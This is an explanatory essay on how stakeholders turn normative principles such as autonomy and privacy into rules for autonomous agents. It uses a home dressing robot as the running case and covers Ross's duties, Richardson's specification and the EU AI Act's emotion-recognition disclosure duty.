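# Eliciting ethical requirements for autonomous agents from normative principles and stakeholder needs

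## Principles, rules and requirements: the background

Eliciting ethical requirements for autonomous agents means finding out and writing down what a robot or piece of software ought to do when its actions affect someone's privacy, safety, dignity or freedom to choose. Suppose a robot is helping someone dress at home, and the person, still undressed, tells it to open the curtains. The robot can open them, but people have to decide beforehand whether it should, because the robot has no tact.

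*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses this robot, then under development, as the running case for a method of settling such questions. The robot's main job is to dress the user, and its second is to monitor the user's well-being, which a human carer would do without thinking of it as a separate task. Mechanical arms pick up and handle the clothes while cameras track the user's posture and the path of each limb. The robot speaks, recognises speech and has a touch screen, and its software may infer distress from the user's voice and face. The user wears a smart watch that takes biometric readings and detects falls. Through the home automation system, the robot can read the temperature, switch the lights and work the curtains. It can also call a remote support team by voice or video.

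"Respect the user's autonomy" is a reason to open the curtains: the user has asked, plainly, in their own home. "Protect the user's privacy" is a reason to leave them shut. Both principles apply, and nothing in either fixes which should give way. The 2022 paper deliberately leaves its principles unranked, so the list offers no help there. The principles are also silent on the finer points. Perhaps the user knows that the neighbours can see in and does not mind, in which case it is unclear what the closed curtains protect. Perhaps a refusal would upset the user badly, which brings in the prevention of harm as well. (The authors' eventual answer is a rule to open the curtains, with an exception for undress and a further one for high distress.)

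A good human carer asks permission before starting, draws the curtains and checks that the room is warm enough. These things are part of the job and few people would think to list them, but somebody has to list them for a robot.

### The working vocabulary

An *autonomous agent* is a system, with or without a physical body, that pursues a goal and chooses its own actions under little human oversight. The dressing robot is one example. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes another, a firefighting drone that uses a thermal camera to look for a fire at a warehouse, reports the exact location to a human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives.

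Finding the fire is a *functional requirement* on the drone because it is part of the drone's purpose. A *non-functional requirement* is a condition on how the machine does its work, and engineers have long written such conditions for performance, dependability and security. The drone also needs some less familiar conditions. There are social reasons not to sound its loud low-battery alarm right beside a person, and its video footage may include bystanders, which raises legal and ethical questions about their privacy. Conditions that address such concerns are *normative requirements*, which Getir Yaman and colleagues treat as a new class of non-functional requirement.

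*Norm* is the loosest of these terms. Townsend and colleagues borrow the phrase "customary rules that govern behavior in groups and societies" as part of a working definition. An example would be the expectation that people call a professor "Professor". A *normative principle* is a general consideration, such as autonomy or privacy, that counts for or against actions in many settings. The paper does not always separate the two terms, and calls dignity a norm in one place and a principle in another. This matters little compared with the difference between a principle and a *rule*, which is an instruction for a particular context, usually of the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". One of the paper's early examples is that when the robot cannot find a garment, it should inform the user. An action is more specific still, such as the robot announcing on a particular morning that it cannot find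 the blue cardigan.

The "unless" part of a rule is a *defeater*, which cancels the rule's response and may replace it with another. For example, the robot has a rule to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. This exception makes sense in a street of low houses but works poorly opposite a tower block, so even a short defeater can depend on a good deal of local knowledge.

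Such knowledge has to come from people. A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, builds, regulates or is affected by the agent, or who speaks for such people. The 2022 paper's list includes users, carers, health practitioners, developers, lawyers, philosophers, community leaders and members of the public. *Elicitation* means finding out what the system has to do, both from stakeholders and from laws, codes and other texts. For example, a carer and an engineer are doing elicitation when the carer points out in a meeting that people often ask for daylight before they are dressed, and the engineer records this as a case to provide for.

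### Five kinds of norm

The method covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Townsend and colleagues illustrate these five kinds of norm using the example of dignity in the care of adults. They start from a legal understanding of dignity as respect for a person's physical and mental integrity, then give a principle and an example action for each kind.

| Kind of norm | What dignity asks for in adult care | Example of an action |
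|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect and support for the user's personal and social identity | Use the person's preferred title, such as Dr, Professor or Rabbi |
| Legal | Treatment that secures privacy, autonomy, independence and involvement in the community | Keep sensitive personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure |
| Ethical | The user's own choice of care and support | Let users do what they have said they prefer to do themselves, such as making tea |
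| Empathetic | Compassion, and meaningful activities that draw on the user's skills | Arrange the home for easy movement, for example by leaving doors open |
| Cultural | Help in keeping to a way of life that the user's religion requires | Include help with religious vestments in the care routine |

The legal principle paraphrases regulations made under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, while the cultural one is based on research by De Voogd and colleagues (2021) into how staff preserve the dignity of migrant patients in palliative care. A team that read only the statute would probably not have considered the vestments.

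The rows overlap. Autonomy appears in the legal row and again, as choice, in the ethical one. Calling someone Rabbi is a matter of both manners and religion. An open door helps a person with a walking frame but reduces privacy, which is listed two rows above. Townsend and colleagues accept the overlap and note that they could have separated the categories more firmly, for instance by treating cultural norms as a subset of social ones, but they wanted the headings to cover the full range of what people expect from a machine in their home. A single action may raise considerations under several headings or all five.

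Letting the categories overlap seems right for a search aid, which is meant to keep people from overlooking concerns. Finding the same concern twice takes a little time, but arguing over which category it belongs to takes more. The categories are also useful after the search, because the consequences of a breach differ. An intrusion on privacy that breaks a social convention may cause embarrassment or shame. If it also breaks a statute, the operator may face a civil action. Legal norms also tend to have fairly definite wording, whereas nobody has written down exactly what counts as dressing a person presentably.

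Townsend and colleagues use "empathetic" to refer to the human capacity to be sensitive to whether things go well or badly for somebody else. They place this capacity, which depends on imagination, in the people who design, program and deploy the machine, and do not propose to build a robot that feels for its user. They take empathy to underlie reasoning about all the other kinds of norm. For example, a designer will write better rules if they can imagine sitting half-dressed in a chair while a machine refuses an instruction.

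The paper is not entirely consistent on this. It also allows for "empathetic rules", which would encode behaviour that people recognise as caring, such as being helpful when the user is upset. The robot would then appear to care without actually caring, and the paper adds that norms of transparency may forbid a machine to mimic care at all. The paper names only four types when labelling its finished rules (social, legal, ethical and cultural), and none of its worked examples is labelled "empathetic". So the second E is best read as a demand on the rule-writers. The paper mentions empathetic rules as a possibility but does not develop them.

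### Where the method came from

In the second half of the 2010s, many organisations published principles for artificial intelligence. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies and government agencies wrote the most. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, privacy in 47, freedom and autonomy in 34 and dignity in 13. No principle appeared in all of them. Documents that used the same word often differed over what it meant, why it mattered and how to put it into effect. Only three specifically addressed developers or designers, although some engineers will have read the 24 that organisations wrote for their own members or staff.

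Critics then complained that one could agree with everything in these documents and still not know what to build. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) credits Mittelstadt with warning in 2019 that principles may stay abstract or symbolic where nothing enforces them. The complaint persists in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, where Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) observe that an engineer can know fairness matters without knowing how to design a fair system, and that valuing human oversight leaves open what form it should take, who should exercise it and at which stage. When they piloted a training course on the subject, participants had trouble even matching an ethical issue they had spotted to the requirement it fell under.

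Some of this difficulty comes from the principles' origin. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) recounts how principle-based AI ethics took its inspiration from medicine, where principles help professionals make ethical judgement calls. A doctor can look at the patient before deciding how a principle applies. With a dressing robot, the rule-writers have to make much of that judgement months earlier, about a user they may never meet.

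Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. They argue that talk of a "gap" wrongly implies a deficit in people's conduct or in the systems they work with. In their account, practitioners often hold sincere ethical commitments, and the institutions around them shape which concerns reach the finished product and which are narrowed, deferred or dropped. If that is right, a better way of turning principles into rules removes only one of the obstacles. A team may write an excellent rule about curtains and then drop it to meet a deadline. Townsend and colleagues similarly concede that the feasibility of their approach depends on organisational realities.

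The 2022 method comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system must do and checks that it does it. The field has dealt for decades with vague requests such as "make it secure", which is no more precise than "respect privacy". Its practitioners commonly divide the work into elicitation, modelling and analysis, assurance, and management, and this method is for elicitation. It fills a gap, since the international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, has nine headings, among them reliability, security and safety, but none for ethics or for social and cultural norms. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop of specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) recommend adding both for autonomous systems, along with privacy and several other qualities.

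The group behind the method formed around a publicly funded project at York. The University of York (2020) described a team of 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers at five British universities, led by the computer scientist Radu Calinescu. Their fields were computer science, engineering, law, mathematics, philosophy and psychology. They were to work on resilient autonomous systems, which cope with faults and surprises, and Calinescu wanted these systems to respect "our social, legal, ethical, empathy and cultural norms and rules". The earlier noun "empathy" fits the reading of the term as a human capacity rather better than the later adjective does. The 2022 paper, by eight York authors, acknowledges the project's funding.

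### The five stages and the authors' own limits

The process takes principles and a description of the machine as its starting material and ends in a set of rules. In outline:

1. Stakeholders identify the norms and high-level principles that matter for this agent in the place where it will work.
2. They find an actionable stand-in, or *proxy*, for each principle (consent for autonomy, say), match the proxies to what the agent can sense and do, and write preliminary rules without exceptions.
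3. They examine each preliminary rule for *SLEEC concerns*, the points at which following it could harm something that a norm protects.
4. They look for conflicts, where two actions are each required but the agent cannot do both, and judge which principle matters more in that context.
5. They extend the rule with defeaters, label it by type, rate its impact on the principles involved, and return it to the third stage until no new concern comes up.

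The 2022 method's five stages can be confused with those of a later, wider process. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out five stages, from listing an agent's capabilities to verifying the built system. The whole of the 2022 method fits inside the second stage.

Townsend and colleagues give two reasons for having people write the rules in the 2022 method. The first is that machines then had limited ability to resolve ethical dilemmas that depend heavily on context or to apply legal reasoning. This reason has weakened, and software engineers now use language models to help repair faulty rule sets. The second reason has weakened less: users will probably want assurance that moral principles govern a machine before they trust it with an elderly parent or a child. Townsend and colleagues also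 doubt that letting a machine decide a hard moral question would settle it, since people who disagreed about the answer would then disagree about the machine's right to give it.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, describes the division of labour between people and agents more directly. In its example, a care robot administers medication, and respecting the user's wishes conflicts with preventing harm. The right course depends on how critical the medicine is. Human stakeholders make the moral choice in advance, and the robot follows the rule they wrote. The stakeholders may choose badly, and the paper does not claim that any particular choice is correct.

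The 2022 paper fairly describes its work as a "proof of concept" that sets aside many questions of feasibility. It uses a handful of rules to show that one can get from "autonomy" to an instruction about curtains by steps that another person could follow and dispute. It does not give the number of stakeholders who took part, and it reports no home trials. It also does not treat a finished rule set as covering everything in the principle behind it. A robot could obey every privacy rule on its list and still intrude on its user in a way nobody had thought to write down.

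## Choosing the principles to start from

The first stage is to list the principles that apply to a particular agent in a particular kind of setting. For the dressing robot, Townsend and colleagues name four. *Beneficence* means that the robot should aim to benefit the user, and *non-maleficence* that it should avoid harming them, physically or psychologically. *Autonomy* means that users make the important decisions about their own lives, so the robot should respect their wishes and obtain their consent or assent. *Privacy* covers the user's personal space during dressing and the lawful handling of any data the robot gathers.

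To draw up such a list, a team needs to know what the robot can do and where it will work, and it needs sources of principles, which may be documents or people. At this stage the team only asks how the setting affects which principles are relevant and what they mean there. Fairness, for example, matters in a different way for software that approves loans than for a machine in a hospital. Privacy varies even within one home. A user's weight is ordinary information between them and their nurse, but the robot would be intruding if it announced that weight in front of visitors. Townsend and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls it "contextual integrity".

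In the 2022 paper, the team is supposed to choose principles in light of the robot's capabilities, but it doesn't list those capabilities until the second stage. Calinescu and colleagues fix this in their 2026 version by specifying the capabilities first. That order seems better, because a team that doesn't know the robot has a camera is unlikely to think of bystanders' privacy.

The list of principles is also not fully settled in the first stage. Townsend and colleagues use only three of their four principles in the second stage, leaving out beneficence. They later say their finished rules serve transparency, explainability and cultural sensitivity, none of which was among the original four.

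### Ross's seven duties

The philosophical model for the list is W. D. Ross's theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross held that several considerations make actions right and that they cannot all be reduced to one. He called them *prima facie duties*. Such a duty holds unless a weightier one opposes it, and it still counts for something when outweighed. The phrase can mislead, because it suggests a duty that vanishes on closer inspection. In Ross's example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of an accident. They should help the victims, but they still owe the friend something for breaking the promise.

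The paper lists seven such duties:

- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and not deceiving people
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for benefits received
- non-maleficence
- benevolence
- self-improvement
- justice

Townsend and colleagues prefer a broad list of principles because a shorter one might omit something that matters to a user, whereas a redundant principle does little damage. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the context, and they postpone that judgement until the stakeholders face an actual conflict.

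Ross's theory also suits the rules they want to write. In it, each principle gives a reason that other reasons can defeat, so a rule can start from one principle and make exceptions for others. Logicians call this reasoning *non-monotonic* because a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, the user's request implies that the robot should open the curtains, but this no longer follows once the robot detects that the user is undressed. The paper's record of that rule also includes the principle that was overridden. If the robot opens the curtains for a highly distressed user, the record lists a gain for autonomy and psychological health and a loss for privacy.

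### One principle or several?

Many philosophers think that Ross's seven duties can be derived from a more basic principle. A utilitarian derives them all from benevolence, so that keeping a promise is right because, and only so far as, it makes lives go better. Brad Hooker (1996) defends a less direct version, rule consequentialism, on which the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best results. Robert Audi (2004) grounds the duties in Kant's humanity formula, which tells us to treat people always as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Both claims have critics, including Alan Thomas, who co-wrote the 2022 paper.

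Townsend and colleagues decline to settle the matter. They reply that someone who derives the duty not to harm from utility or from respect for humanity still accepts that duty and disputes only whether it is fundamental. Even if a philosopher shortened the list, a robot's designers could keep using the long one.

This reply works as long as the team is only compiling a list, since a Kantian, a rule consequentialist and a follower of Ross could all include privacy. Some utilitarians would hesitate. Suppose the robot's camera records the user undressed, but nobody ever watches the recording and the user never finds out. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own results, may find nothing wrong with that recording. For such a person, privacy is a useful rule of thumb rather than a true principle.

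The reply does less well when principles conflict, because a derived principle gets its weight from whatever it is derived from. For example, a user might be undressed, know that the neighbours can see in, and calmly ask again for the curtains to be opened. The paper's final rule keeps them shut unless the user becomes highly distressed. A utilitarian could perhaps defend this, since distress is some evidence that refusing does more harm than the exposure would. Someone who starts from Kant's formula would probably object that the robot overrides a competent adult's decision about their own body and gives way only when they become highly distressed. The two would write different rules even though both accept autonomy and privacy.

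Ross offers no formula for such cases and leaves them to judgement. Townsend and colleagues do the same, holding that people can reasonably find one reason more important than another without measuring both on a single scale. A utilitarian would say that there is such a scale, and that the stakeholders' verdict could be wrong by it. Townsend and colleagues have therefore not stayed out of the debate as completely as they suggest.

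Starting from several principles is still defensible on practical grounds. A team that adopted utility as its only principle would have to estimate how an open curtain affects everyone's well-being and persuade every stakeholder who isn't a utilitarian. According to the paper, though, a single principle might be enough for the very simplest uses.

### Lists from medicine, and what they add

Many AI ethics documents draw on the four principles of bioethics, an approach philosophers call *principlism*. Townsend and colleagues describe the four as a variation on Ross's list that drops some duties and adds autonomy. The table compares both lists with the principles the authors name for the dressing robot.

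| Principle | Ross | Bioethics | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolence or beneficence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fidelity | Yes | No | No |
| Reparation | Yes | No | No |
| Gratitude | Yes | No | No |
| Self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Autonomy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | Yes |

Only two of the robot's four principles come from Ross, so his contribution is more the structure of the list than its content. Autonomy is the important addition, because both conflicts the paper discusses for the robot, one over the curtains and one over a user who refuses medicine or clothes, set autonomy against another principle. A team using only Ross's seven principles would have to treat the user's wishes as part of the user's welfare, and would find it easier to overrule them.

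Some of the duties that bioethics drops are still useful to a robot's designers. If the robot tells the user that it will call the support team, fidelity is a reason to make sure it does. If it bruises the user's arm, reparation requires someone, presumably the operator, to apologize and perhaps pay compensation. The paper observes that reparation has counterparts in law. Gratitude and self-improvement seem to be of little use here.

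Luciano Floridi and colleagues (2018) proposed a fifth principle for AI, *explicability*, under which people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is answerable for it. Townsend and colleagues call this a plausible extension. The curtain rule applies it by having the robot tell the user that the curtains cannot open while the user is undressed. A designer with only "autonomy" on the list might have produced a robot that refuses without explanation, although one could argue that autonomy already covers the explanation, since a user who knows the reason can get dressed and ask again.

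The paper also supports including the ethics of care, which centres moral action on relationships between people, and virtues such as patience, kindness and tolerance. These are harder to add to a list of principles. Like empathy, virtues belong to the people who write the rules, though a designer can turn patience into a rule about how long the robot waits before repeating a prompt. Care ethicists have also often distrusted general principles, because good care responds to a particular person. Adding "care" to the list keeps it under consideration but does not answer that objection.

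### Where the principles come from

Townsend and colleagues sort their sources into ten kinds and mark which of the five SLEEC headings each can inform. Laws and regulations inform one heading. Rights-based instruments, international conventions, ethics guidance, and codes of conduct and standards each inform two, and religious doctrines, customs and cultural texts inform three. Only ethical theories, community engagement, domain experts and members of the public cover all five, and the last three of these involve consulting people. A team that works only from documents will therefore tend to find many legal and ethical principles but little about manners or religion, for which the paper also recommends the testimony of a community's members and leaders.

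The written sources differ in how specific they are. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), on which the paper draws, calls for systems to be lawful, ethical and technically robust, and sets seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and environmental well-being. For a later care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, Calinescu and colleagues arrange such sources in layers. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles are at the top because they apply to AI everywhere. Technical standards from ISO/IEC and IEEE come next, followed by binding regional law and then sector-specific rules and guidance, such as those of Britain's Care Quality Commission.

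The place where an agent will be used determines which of these layers are binding. Calinescu and colleagues treat the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation as mandatory for their robot because they intend it for use in the EU.

### A duty that nobody may trade away

One of the paper's finished rules is that the robot should inform the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. The rule is labelled both legal and ethical, and has no exceptions. In 2022 the AI Act was still only a 2021 proposal, so the paper says that such a system "may" trigger a duty to disclose.

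That duty is now law. Article 50(3) of the adopted Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires deployers of an emotion-recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. Article 50(5) requires them to do so clearly, and no later than the first interaction or exposure. The Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with no grace period for this duty. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A care company that places the robot in a client's home would count, but a daughter who buys one for her father probably would not.

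Detecting distress may not always count as emotion recognition under the Act, which defines the term as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* on ai-act-law.eu gives the Act's examples of emotions, including sadness, anger and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software that only detects that a tight sleeve is hurting someone might therefore not be subject to the duty. But the curtain rule needs software that infers from a person's face and voice that a refusal has upset them, and the duty almost certainly applies to that.

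The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the article that deployers must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. The 2022 rule mentions only the user, so it would not cover a visiting grandchild. The notice may be written, spoken or an icon. The AI Act does not require it to give the reasons for using the system, but data protection law may. A rule closer to the adopted text would require telling each person that the robot infers emotions when they first come within range of its cameras or microphone.

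Suppose that the notice would frighten an anxious user. Non-maleficence then counts against giving it, and if transparency were only an ethical principle, the stakeholders could write an exception. Article 50(3) exempts only systems that the law permits to detect, prevent or investigate crime. The team can choose gentler wording or switch the feature off, but it can't omit the notice to spare the user distress. Fines under the article can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Townsend and colleagues allow for the difference between ethical principles and legal duties when they write that agents should be sensitive to norms and, in some crucial legal cases, compliant with them. Their unranked list will still contain some duties that stakeholders are not free to rank.

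Giving the notice doesn't settle whether the robot should read faces at all. The Commission's guidelines say that informing people does not in itself make the use lawful. They also classify every emotion-recognition system as high-risk unless the Act prohibits it, as it does in workplaces and education. (A home where a paid carer works is arguably a workplace, at least for the carer, so a careful team would consult a lawyer.) High-risk systems have to meet further requirements, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, reports that they postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a care company must tell people about the robot's emotion recognition but does not have to meet the Act's further safeguards for it.

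Those safeguards matter because the technology may not work well. *Recital 44* of the Act expresses "serious concerns" about its scientific basis, since people show emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so inconsistently. Even if a user receives clear and timely notice of a feature, it could still misread them.

### What existing guidelines may leave out

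A list of principles drawn from published guidelines will reflect the people who wrote them. In Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's review of 84 documents, more than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. Only six documents included solidarity. This could be because solidarity matters little for AI or because the people who would have raised it did not write the guidelines, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

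This could directly affect the dressing robot. In some families, the adult children share decisions about a parent's care, and the parent expects them to. A team working from the usual documents would start with a principle about the individual user's consent but none about obligations between relatives. Perhaps individual consent should prevail anyway, but the team should discuss the question explicitly.

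The robot's four principles also concern the user almost exclusively. If a wife asks for the curtains to be opened while her husband is asleep in the room, the decision is partly about fairness between them, but the robot's list omits justice, which both Ross and bioethics include. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) address such dilemmas, in which one system affects several users, in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*. They call for, among other work, a catalogue of ethical principles that AI researchers have not yet used.

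Townsend and colleagues try to reduce the problem by looking beyond official AI guidelines to moral philosophy, which they see as converging on a fairly small set of candidate principles. This helps somewhat, since Ross's fidelity and reparation are easy to overlook when reading only the four principles of bioethics. But Ross, Kant and the utilitarians all belong to the Western tradition, so their agreement is limited evidence of what people elsewhere would want on the list.

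Calinescu and colleagues expect that applying their method to real agents will expose gaps in the published frameworks. That is plausible, although their own worked example mostly reveals capabilities the robot lacked. A team is more likely to notice a missing principle when someone objects to a proposed rule and nothing on the list explains the objection. The team then needs to be willing to add to the list. The 2022 paper calls its principles "non-exhaustive" but later makes the idealised assumption that the initial set is complete. It is safer to treat the set as non-exhaustive.

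## From principles to proxies, capabilities and first rules

The second stage turns the list of principles into a first set of rules, by way of proxies and the robot's capabilities.

### Proxies and capabilities

A principle such as autonomy identifies something that makes actions right, but it is too general to determine what a robot should do with the shirt in its gripper. A proxy has to be narrower and closer to action. Townsend and colleagues give consent as a proxy for autonomy. For transparency, their example is that users should be able to ask for information about the agent's decisions and inferences.

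For the dressing robot, stakeholders identify six proxies. The proxies for autonomy are the user's consent or assent and the user's instructions, which keep the user in control. Those for non-maleficence are physical and psychological well-being, and those for privacy are visual and informational privacy. Some of these proxies are much closer to specific actions than others. A robot can wait for a "yes", but "psychological well-being" is hardly easier to act on than "avoid harm" until someone decides that the robot should watch for signs of distress.

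Roboticists who know the machine's hardware and software then describe its capabilities. The paper's table has 16 entries across seven components, and some overlap. For example, the user can give assent (twice misprinted as "accent") by voice or on the touch screen, and both the cameras and the smart watch help to assess health. The list matters because the robot can help or harm the user only through what it can sense and do. It also keeps people from writing rules the robot cannot follow, such as a rule about facial expressions for a machine that cannot recognise them.

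### Linking the two lists

Stakeholders next consider how each capability might affect each principle or proxy. Six proxies and 16 capabilities make 96 pairs, though a team could dismiss many of them quickly. Four questions guide the conversation:

- How far does the principle extend?
- What is its essence, and what is it made up of?
- What does it protect, or mean, in this particular use?
- Given what the agent can do, how could the principle or its proxy work in practice?

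Part of the resulting map looks like this:

| Principle | Proxy | Capability | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Consent or assent | Voice recognition | The user can agree or refuse aloud |
| Autonomy | Instructions | Voice recognition | The user can tell the robot what to do |
| Non-maleficence | Psychological well-being | Voice synthesis | The robot can reassure the user |
| Non-maleficence | Physical and psychological well-being | Voice call to support | The robot can get help for a user in distress |
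| Privacy | Visual privacy | Voice call to support | Nobody sees a user who may be undressed |
| Privacy | Visual privacy | Curtain control | Closed curtains block the view from outside |

Different people contribute different links. Healthcare professionals connect voice synthesis with psychological health, while an engineer might have thought of voice synthesis only as a way to report progress. The voice call has links to both privacy and well-being because the designers made it voice-only in case the user was undressed.

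The map is weaker where it follows a capability's purpose too closely. Townsend and colleagues link voice recognition to autonomy because its only purpose is to let the user give instructions. But the microphone will also pick up the user's phone call to their doctor, which affects informational privacy. They consider this kind of side effect elsewhere, noting that a motion sensor may have little effect on privacy if it uses infrared or ultrasound, but a considerable effect if it uses a camera. A team should check every capability on its list for such side effects, including those with an innocent purpose.

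### The first rules

The team then questions the intention behind each capability and writes preliminary rules. The paper gives three examples:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them.
- When the robot cannot find a garment, it should inform the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot should call support using video.

The curtain rule comes directly from the proxy of instructions. However, the link between curtain control and visual privacy would suggest a different rule, to close the curtains before dressing begins. A link therefore shows only that a rule could be useful at that point, and people still have to decide what the rule should be. The paper contains little about how they decide.

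The "fully dressed" condition in the video rule protects privacy, so the rule accounts for two principles before the team has reached the stage for handling conflicts. But it doesn't cover a distressed user who is only half dressed. A voice call is the obvious solution, though it needs its own rule.

### Specification, deduction and weighing

Philosophers call this kind of narrowing *specification*. Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), and Townsend and colleagues describe their approach as "specificationist". Richardson wanted an alternative to two older ways of getting from principles to decisions.

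One of these is deduction, in which someone reasons that the robot must respect privacy, that opening the curtains now would violate privacy, and that the curtains must therefore stay shut. But the principle of autonomy supports an equally valid argument for opening them. If both principles hold without exception, the robot has contradictory orders. Deduction also assumes we already know what counts as violating privacy, which is often the hard part.

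The other is weighing, or *balancing*, in which people leave the principles unchanged and judge which matters more in the case at hand. Ross relied on balancing. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes Richardson's complaint that intuitive balancing suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". If one carer feels privacy matters more and another feels autonomy does, neither has given the other a reason to change their mind.

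In specification, the team changes the norm itself, adding details of when, where, how, by whom or to whom it applies until it fits the situation. "Respect the user's privacy" might become "while dressing the user, close the curtains so that the neighbours cannot see in". Richardson requires that any action satisfying the narrower norm also satisfy the original, a condition he calls *extensional narrowing*. The added details must also have substance and be relevant to the norm, so declaring an exception is not enough.

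In Richardson's own example, the parents of a severely malformed newborn ask the hospital to withhold food and water. Three norms apply: one against deliberate killing, one in favour of respecting parents' reasonable choices, and one requiring medical staff to benefit their patients. Richardson narrows the norm about parents to cover only choices that respect the child's rights. If the request violates those rights, the norm no longer supports it, so the conflict between parental choice and the child's protection disappears.

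Townsend and colleagues take from this tradition the view that applying a principle always involves judgement and may lead people to revise it. For example, stakeholders discussing the curtains may realise that by "privacy" they meant control over who sees them rather than staying out of sight. They would then have reason to rewrite more than one rule.

### Could specification justify any rule?

The newborn case also shows why critics worry that the method lets people decide what they want and then specify whichever norm stands in the way. Richardson considers another specification, which he attributes to the mother, that narrows the norm against killing so that it generally protects humans who have attained self-consciousness, and those with the potential for it who would not be better off dead. This version might not protect her child, which could help the parents' case, whereas narrowing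 the norm about parental choice could defeat it.

Carson Strong argues in *Specified Principlism* (2000) that the method gives no practical help with detailed clinical cases. He describes an infant with trisomy 18, serious heart defects and an oesophagus that does not reach her stomach, who has a 10% chance of surviving her first year. Her parents refuse surgery and want to stop nutrition and hydration. Under Richardson's narrower norm, the doctors should respect the parents' choice as long as it respects the child's rights, but the norm does not specify whether she has a right to the surgery, which is what the doctors need to know.

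Strong prefers *casuistry*, which means comparing a hard case with clearer ones. He compares the infant with a child who has a mild chromosomal condition, whom doctors should treat, and with one born without most of the brain, whose parents may refuse treatment. He finds her case closer to the second. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* replies that casuistry is similar to specification in structure and function. This seems right to me, at least for the comparison of cases, because Strong has to pick out survival and cognitive prospects as the facts that matter, and someone specifying a norm would have to do the same.

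Gert, Culver and Clouser (2000), in *Common morality versus specified principlism*, trace the problem to an earlier step, the use of free-standing principles. They see morality as a complete public system that includes rules, ideals, a list of morally relevant features and a procedure for deciding when breaking a rule is justified. A team that has only "autonomy" and "privacy" lacks such a procedure, however precisely it specifies them. The later stages of the 2022 method partly provide one, but only for a single robot.

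Richardson answers the charge of arbitrariness with a test of coherence. A specification is defensible if it helps the norms that people accept on reflection to support one another. This test does rule out some specifications. In the paper's confidentiality example, users may permit disclosure. If users may waive privacy over their medical records, a team needs to explain why they may not waive it over their bedroom window. One possible reason is that the robot may be unable to tell whether the user knows that the neighbours are watching. Without such a reason, the curtain rule fits badly with the rule about records.

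Testing for coherence is a good way to catch a rule that someone has invented to get a convenient answer, but it is less useful when the user does not share the team's whole outlook. A team that consistently put safety ahead of choice could write a coherent set of paternalistic rules, and a team that put choice first could write an equally coherent set of permissive ones. *Principlism's Balancing Act* makes a related objection, that both specifying and balancing depend on some account of what is good and bad for people. The proxy of psychological well-being plainly depends on such an account.

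*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) defends weighing values against Richardson's criticism. It distinguishes intuitive balancing from deliberative balancing, in which people give reasons for ranking one value above another, and Richardson's criticism applies mainly to the intuitive kind. The paper also points out that Richardson himself weighs considerations when deciding whether using disposable nappies is acceptable. Its main objection is that a finished specification hides the reasoning behind it. For example, a rule that the robot may call by video only when the user is fully dressed doesn't show how much privacy counted against the value of letting a carer see the user's face.

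This is a good reason to keep the map alongside the rules, but a weaker reason to give up rules, because the dressing robot cannot deliberate as a doctor can and someone has to weigh the considerations beforehand. Another objection in the same paper is that a rulebook detailed enough for medicine would be too unwieldy to use. A computer can easily look up a thousand rules, but the people who write and check them may still find that many unmanageable.

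### What a proxy can lose

Richardson's narrowing condition is also a useful test for proxies. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* explains that a patient may change their mind before becoming incompetent and never update the directive. A doctor who then follows the directive satisfies the rule without respecting the patient's autonomy.

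A proxy for consent can fail in the same way. When the robot asks whether it may begin, a user with dementia may say "yes" because they say yes to most questions. Another user may refuse twice and then give in because they are tired of being asked, or may agree because a daughter who is late for work is waiting. In each case the voice-recognition software detects agreement, so the proxy is satisfied and the robot proceeds, but the user may not have understood the question or chosen freely.

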